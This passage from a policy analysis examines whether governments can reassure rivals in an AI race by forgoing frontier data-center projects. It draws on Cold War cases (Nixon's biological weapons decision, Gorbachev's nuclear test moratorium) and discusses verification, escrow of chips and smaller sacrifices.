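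In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) is more hopeful about reassurance through risky concessions. Kydd's central result is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy states to take risks for mutual cooperation. A concession is risky because the other side may accept it and give nothing in return. A state that badly wants cooperation will take that chance, but one that would rather exploit its rival has less reason to.

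In Kydd's model, the sender hopes to gain lasting cooperation, which trustworthy states value more than aggressive ones do. Patell and Guest's argument instead concerns a sender that hopes to gain enough time without interference to become dominant, and aggressive states value that more. A forgone project is therefore a more credible signal while both sides doubt that AI can provide a decisive strategic advantage than once they expect it to.

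*Signaling under the Security Dilemma* tested Kydd's model in a set of laboratory experiments and found strong support for the direction of its predicted effects. This is encouraging, although no laboratory can offer players anything like permanent dominance.

### Why the signal might not last

Patell and Guest's power shift problem concerns the size of the sacrifice. A government that cancels a site today still needs trading partners and fears retaliation, so its behavior now may be a poor guide to how it would behave if AI freed it from both. Being trusted also becomes more valuable as AI improves. If an aggressive government came to think that dominance was within reach, the value of being trusted might rise from 15 to 100 while the site was still worth 25, and it would then give up the site. The sacrifice remains a credible signal only if the government can't reach dominance without what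 it gave up.

Leaders and their aims can change. This type shift problem undermines most formal models of signaling, which assume that a state stays either restrained or aggressive, and it means that a signal loses value over time.

Suppose a canceled project leaves an American official 81% confident that China is conditionally restrained, but the official sees a 10% chance each year that a restrained China will become unrestrained. After five years without further evidence, the official's confidence should fall to 0.81 × 0.9⁵, or about 48%, ignoring the chance that an unrestrained China becomes restrained. Governments can slow this decline by renewing the signal, and Patell and Guest think continuing diplomacy helps for this reason. Governments can also give up things that a new leader couldn't quickly get back.

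### Seven tests

These tests follow from the condition and from the two problems that threaten it.

1. The project was feasible and had money behind it. A government that lacked the chips or the funds has given up nothing, so C is zero whatever its intentions. Signed chip orders and power contracts are good evidence here.
2. The government had the power to decide. When a company cancels a site, outsiders learn about the company.
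3. The project would have mattered at the frontier. A restrained government and an aggressive one place about the same value on an ordinary data center, so giving one up doesn't tell them apart.
4. The rival can verify that the work stopped. Otherwise an aggressive government can collect the trust without paying for it.
5. The capacity did not move elsewhere. A government that cancels one site and expands another has paid little more than the cost of moving.
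6. Restarting would be slow or visible. If the government could resume in secret next month, it has given up a month. A slow restart also offers some protection against a change of leaders, because the rival would have time to react.
7. The government gave restraint as its reason. This is cheap talk on its own, but a rival who hears no reason will look for an ordinary one, such as cost, and will usually find it. A public statement also gives critics at home something to hold the government to.

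In *Getting Your Message Across*, Bowen (2021) studies nine Soviet attempts to reassure the United States during the Cold War, and argues that American policymakers believed a signal when Soviet leaders had risked their own political position to send it, for instance by going against the army. By Bowen's count, the Americans assessed five of the nine correctly. On this argument, a leader who cancels a project the generals want is more believable than one who cancels a project nobody will miss, even if the two projects cost the same.

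### The American biological weapons program

On November 25, 1969, Richard Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons program. Over the next three years, the United States destroyed its stocks while American and foreign reporters watched. At about the same time, the Soviet Union decided to build a huge program to make more effective germs through genetic engineering. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, lists distrust of Nixon's decision among the reasons.

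In August 1972, four Soviet officials led by the health minister, Boris Petrovsky, visited former weapons facilities that the United States was turning into cancer laboratories. The conversion had hardly begun, so they saw a building much as the Army had left it. Petrovsky complained that the visit had been superficial.

Soviet scientists in the secret program told Zilinskas and a colleague in interviews that they had to attend KGB briefings, where officers said that the United States was still developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. Some of the scientists thought this was a crude appeal to patriotism. Anyone who knew that the American government laboratories had closed could still believe another claim, that the work had moved to universities and private companies.

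Several people in Moscow had reasons to prefer that version. Military intelligence routinely exaggerated American capabilities to help generals get money for weapons. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov wanted funding for modern biology and, according to former colleagues, saw that the leadership would sooner pay for a weapon than for medicines. Yefim Smirnov, the general who ran the existing program, wanted to keep it and probably to expand it.

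In 1970, a US Army journal ran an article about "ethnic weapons" that would affect only some races. In the Soviet Union, an article like that would almost always have had official approval, and Zilinskas thinks Soviet officers assumed this one did too.

American intelligence may have done more damage than the journal. The historian Raymond Garthoff writes that Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet general who secretly worked for the FBI and CIA, passed Moscow false reports that a clandestine American program continued after Nixon's decision. If so, American intelligence was undermining the signal that Nixon's decision had sent.

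Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known that the American program was over but may not have passed this on. This account is partly inference, because the Soviet documents remain secret. The Soviet Union might also have expanded its program whatever Nixon did, since its scientists were falling behind in genetics and its armed forces wanted nearly any new technology the Americans had.

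Nixon's decision does well on the first two tests, because the weapons existed and the president could get rid of them. It does less well on whether the weapons mattered. One reason the United States closed the program was that biological weapons were not militarily useful, and an aggressive government might drop a useless weapon too. Zilinskas suggests that the decision may have encouraged Soviet officials who already doubted the value of biological weapons. If so, it was evidence about the weapons more than about American intentions.

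The decision failed as a signal mainly because observers couldn't verify that the work had stopped rather than moved. A weapons laboratory can fit inside an ordinary research building, so the Soviet visitors could confirm that one laboratory had closed but couldn't rule out others. A frontier data center is much harder to hide. But the claim that the work had moved to private companies would be even easier to believe about AI, since private companies already do most of it in America.

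### The Soviet halt to nuclear tests

On July 29, 1985, Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would stop testing nuclear weapons on August 6, and he invited the United States to join. He extended the halt several times, the last time until January 1, 1987, as the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1* reported. The United States refused throughout, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

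The day before the Soviet halt in nuclear testing began, Ronald Reagan told reporters his main objection, which was that the Soviet Union had just finished the tests for its new missiles and the United States had not yet done its comparable tests, so a mutual halt would keep the Americans from catching up (transcript in the Reagan Library's *Administration Goals and Accomplishments*, 1985). The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets to End Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* reported that NATO specialists agreed Moscow had already carried out the tests it needed for its SS-24 and SS-25 missiles. *Why the U.S. Must Test Nuclear Weapons*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, went further and claimed that Moscow had greatly increased its testing from 1982 to 1984 to prepare for the announcement.

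The White House also doubted that the halt would last. In a December 1985 statement (Reagan Library, 1985), it recalled that the Soviet Union had broken a moratorium a quarter of a century earlier with some 40 explosions over several weeks. The Soviet test sites and weapons laboratories were still there, so Moscow could do the same again.

Some American objections did not depend on whether the Soviets were sincere. According to a March 1986 statement (Reagan Library, 1986), the United States needed a moderate level of testing for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons to deter attack. Washington might therefore have refused to join even if it had believed Gorbachev.

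The American counteroffer had a weakness similar to that of the Soviet offer. On the day Gorbachev announced the halt, the White House invited Soviet experts to bring their own instruments to Nevada and measure an American test, according to a statement in the Reagan Library (1985). Such a visit could have helped verify limits on the size of explosions. But the United States was going to hold its tests anyway, so it gave up little by letting the experts measure one.

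American officials were no more impressed in private. *Note From Jack Matlock of the National Security Council Staff*, written in August 1986, called the halt a centerpiece of Soviet propaganda that was beginning to succeed with Congress and America's allies. Matlock saw nothing new on verification in Gorbachev's latest speech, which repeated an earlier reference to instruments that a private group had installed.

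By then, though, the halt may have become harder for Gorbachev to sustain. In a report on Soviet media from the same week, held by the Reagan Library, American government analysts noted that he had made unusual efforts to justify the extension to his own public and might be under pressure to resume testing. On Bowen's theory, that pressure should have made him more believable. A halt that begins just after a series of tests requires almost no sacrifice for the first few months, but it requires a large one when the designers have new weapons waiting to be tested.

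| Test | American biological weapons, 1969 | Soviet nuclear tests, 1985 |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible, with money behind it | Yes | Yes, though critics thought Moscow had finished the tests it needed |
| The government's decision | Yes | Yes |
| Mattered at the frontier | Doubtful, given the weapons' limited military use | Disputed at first, more plausible by 1986 |
| Rival could verify the stop | Only at the sites it visited | Mostly, since large explosions shake the ground far away |
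| Did not move elsewhere | Moscow claimed that it had | Little sign that it had |
| Slow or visible restart | Possible to hide | Visible but quick |
| Restraint as the stated reason | Only in part | Yes |

Gorbachev had more success when he gave up forces he already had. Documents published by the National Security Archive show that he agreed to eliminate newly deployed SS-23 missiles while negotiating the INF Treaty. Bowen lists the 1988 Soviet troop cuts among the signals that Washington assessed correctly. Giving up the missiles was part of a bargain, so it isn't a pure test of unilateral sacrifice, but they were too new for anyone to argue that Moscow no longer had a use for them.

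### Canceling a one-gigawatt site

Suppose Washington canceled a training site with one gigawatt of computing equipment. Based on Epoch AI's figures for Abilene, the site would have cost about $38 billion and held about 1.24 million H100-equivalents in roughly ten buildings. An early cancellation would save most of that money, so the sacrifice would be the lost capability.

The strength of the signal depends heavily on when the project is canceled. At Abilene, about 16 months passed between the start of land clearing and the first building going into service. If Washington canceled a similar site while it was still a field, a restart would give Beijing more than a year's warning before the first building opened. But Beijing might doubt that anyone had ever meant to build it.

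Canceling a project later removes doubt about whether it was real but makes it easier to restart. Abilene's third and fourth buildings looked finished from above in late March 2026, and Epoch AI thinks they were running about two months later. Buildings left finished but empty could likewise be running within a couple of months if chips were available. Washington could make a restart slower by canceling late and then removing equipment that takes a long time to replace, such as the main substation. Satellites could confirm that the substation was gone.

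Even then, the developer might rent the computing power it had planned to build. Chinese companies reportedly rented the equivalent of about 1 million H100s abroad in 2026, which would replace four fifths of this site. Rented chips are often scattered or busy with other work, so they can't fully replace one large campus. But OpenAI has leased a single campus of 10 gigawatts, and a developer with that much capacity could make up for the loss of one gigawatt by rescheduling its work.

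More efficient training could make forgoing the site an empty gesture, even if no one cheats. Suppose the computing needed to train a given model halves every year. A training run that would fill the one-gigawatt site today would then need 500 megawatts in a year and 250 megawatts in two. Abilene, at 824 megawatts, could handle it after about three and a half months. Washington would do better to promise not to train models above a certain level of capability, or to accept a computing limit that falls over time, than to give up a particular site.

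A Chinese cancellation on this scale would be harder to believe. A gigawatt of Huawei's less efficient chips would equal about 480,000 H100-equivalents, nearly six times Epoch AI's estimate for Horinger. American officials would probably conclude that China cancelled because it couldn't get the chips. Beijing would send a clearer signal by giving up something it plainly has, such as the use of Horinger for training.

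### What inspectors would need to establish

Patell and Guest distinguish between two claims that a rival would need to believe. The first is that the AI systems it knows about behave as promised, and the second is that there are no highly capable systems it doesn't know about. They take this distinction from Baker and colleagues (2025), who study how countries could verify agreements on AI.

Confirming that nobody is using a canceled site is the easier job. Satellites can show whether the cooling fans are turning and the parking lots are full, and inspectors can check the halls for chips.

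Ruling out a replacement is far harder. Harack and colleagues (2025), whom Patell and Guest also cite, discuss the difficulty of verifying negative claims about AI. Inspectors can't prove that there is no hidden site, however many empty buildings they find. For the one-gigawatt site, they would have to trace nearly half a million chips to wherever the supplier sent them instead. They would also need records of large rental contracts, including those with foreign providers, and some way to tell whether the developer had started an equally large training run at another site.

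Patell and Guest think that ruling out secret data centers might mean tracking large amounts of computing across the whole country. Companies would resist for fear of losing trade secrets. The inspection needed to make one cancellation believable is therefore close to what a general limit on training would need. A government that accepted such inspection would give stronger evidence of conditional restraint than the cancellation itself.

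The earlier example of the American official shows what inspection is worth. There, seeing China forgo a frontier project raised the official's belief in its conditional restraint from 30% to 81%, on the assumption that a restrained China would do this 10% of the time and an aggressive one only 1%. If an aggressive China would do so 8% of the time, the result is:

(0.30 × 0.10) / (0.30 × 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.08) = 0.030 / 0.086 ≈ 35%

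Suppose that 1 of those 8 percentage points represents cases where China really gives up the work, and the other 7 represent cases where it quietly moves the work elsewhere. If inspectors would expose 5 of those 7, an aggressive China could pass as restrained only 3% of the time, and the official's belief would rise to 59%. Perfect inspection would bring it back to 81%. Even with inspectors who miss some of the cheating, a canceled site would raise the official's belief by 29 points, compared with 5 points without inspection.

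### Smaller sacrifices

A government could keep its data centers and cap the size of its largest training run. This suits the condition well because a restrained government would lose little, since it could keep serving customers and training smaller models, while an aggressive one would lose the models it wants most. But inspectors would have to know what the chips were computing as well as where they were, and the government could lift the cap quickly. A model trained below the cap might also help researchers design a stronger successor, which Patell and Guest call the succession problem in discussing attempts to build permanent limits into AI systems.

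Delaying a site is easier to verify and easier to justify at home. American frontier companies are so closely matched that one could lose its lead through a six-month delay. But a delay has the same weakness as the Soviet moratorium, because rivals will suspect that the builder was waiting for electrical transformers or chips anyway. It would help if the builder announced the delay when the equipment was already on hand and said in advance what the rival could do to get it extended.

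With escrow, a government would forfeit a deposit if it broke its word, but it would not have to give up the asset permanently. Patell and Guest see three difficulties.

The first problem is deciding when to return the deposit, because an aggressive government could wait to get its money back and then attack. Their most practical answer is to deposit computing power. The United States could house a large number of AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely as long as it kept its promise. If it broke the promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips. Harack and colleagues discuss a similar arrangement for international agreements. The developer of the canceled site might move the chips it had already bought to such a country, under a rule against using them for frontier training.

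The power shift problem also makes it hard to set the size of the deposit. Patell and Guest suggest raising the deposit as the economy grows, or depositing things AI can't make more plentiful, such as prized historical artifacts. But the threat of losing such artifacts seems unlikely to deter a government planning world domination.

Finally, a country strong enough to overpower its rivals could take the deposit back. The host can reduce this danger by being ready to destroy the chips at the first sign of an attack, which would force the attacker to strike in two places at once. But the host could also destroy the chips over a false alarm, and few governments would risk billions of dollars of equipment that way.

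### Does a sacrifice reward the rival?

One objection is that if America gives up a project and China doesn't, China gains ground. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in April 1972 while secretly expanding its own program. Anyone who thinks China would do the same has reason to oppose canceling any American project.

Patell and Guest argue that reassurance serves a country's own interest because it makes a preventive war less likely. This is a partial reply, and it works best when the country keeps its capability and only limits how it uses it. A country that forgoes a frontier project also loses some capability, so it has to weigh a lower risk of war against a weaker position if its rival keeps going. Patell and Guest also worry that an adversary might learn to demand further commitments, some of them unreasonable.

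The United States could risk being wrong about Moscow in 1972 because it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A government that expects AI to be decisive may have no comparable safeguard, which is a good reason not to start by forgoing its largest project.

Starting small works only if the rival responds in proportion. By giving up a project one sixth the size of the site in the earlier example, the restrained government would lose 1 and the aggressive one about 4. If the rival responded with complete trust, worth 15 to an aggressive government, the aggressive government would willingly give up the project. If the rival responded with a sixth as much trust, worth about 1.7 to the restrained government and 2.5 to the aggressive one, only the restrained government would gain from giving it up.

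A restrained government could then lose at most 1, instead of 6, to a rival that gave nothing back. The government could stop there, or give up a larger project if the rival had given up something too.
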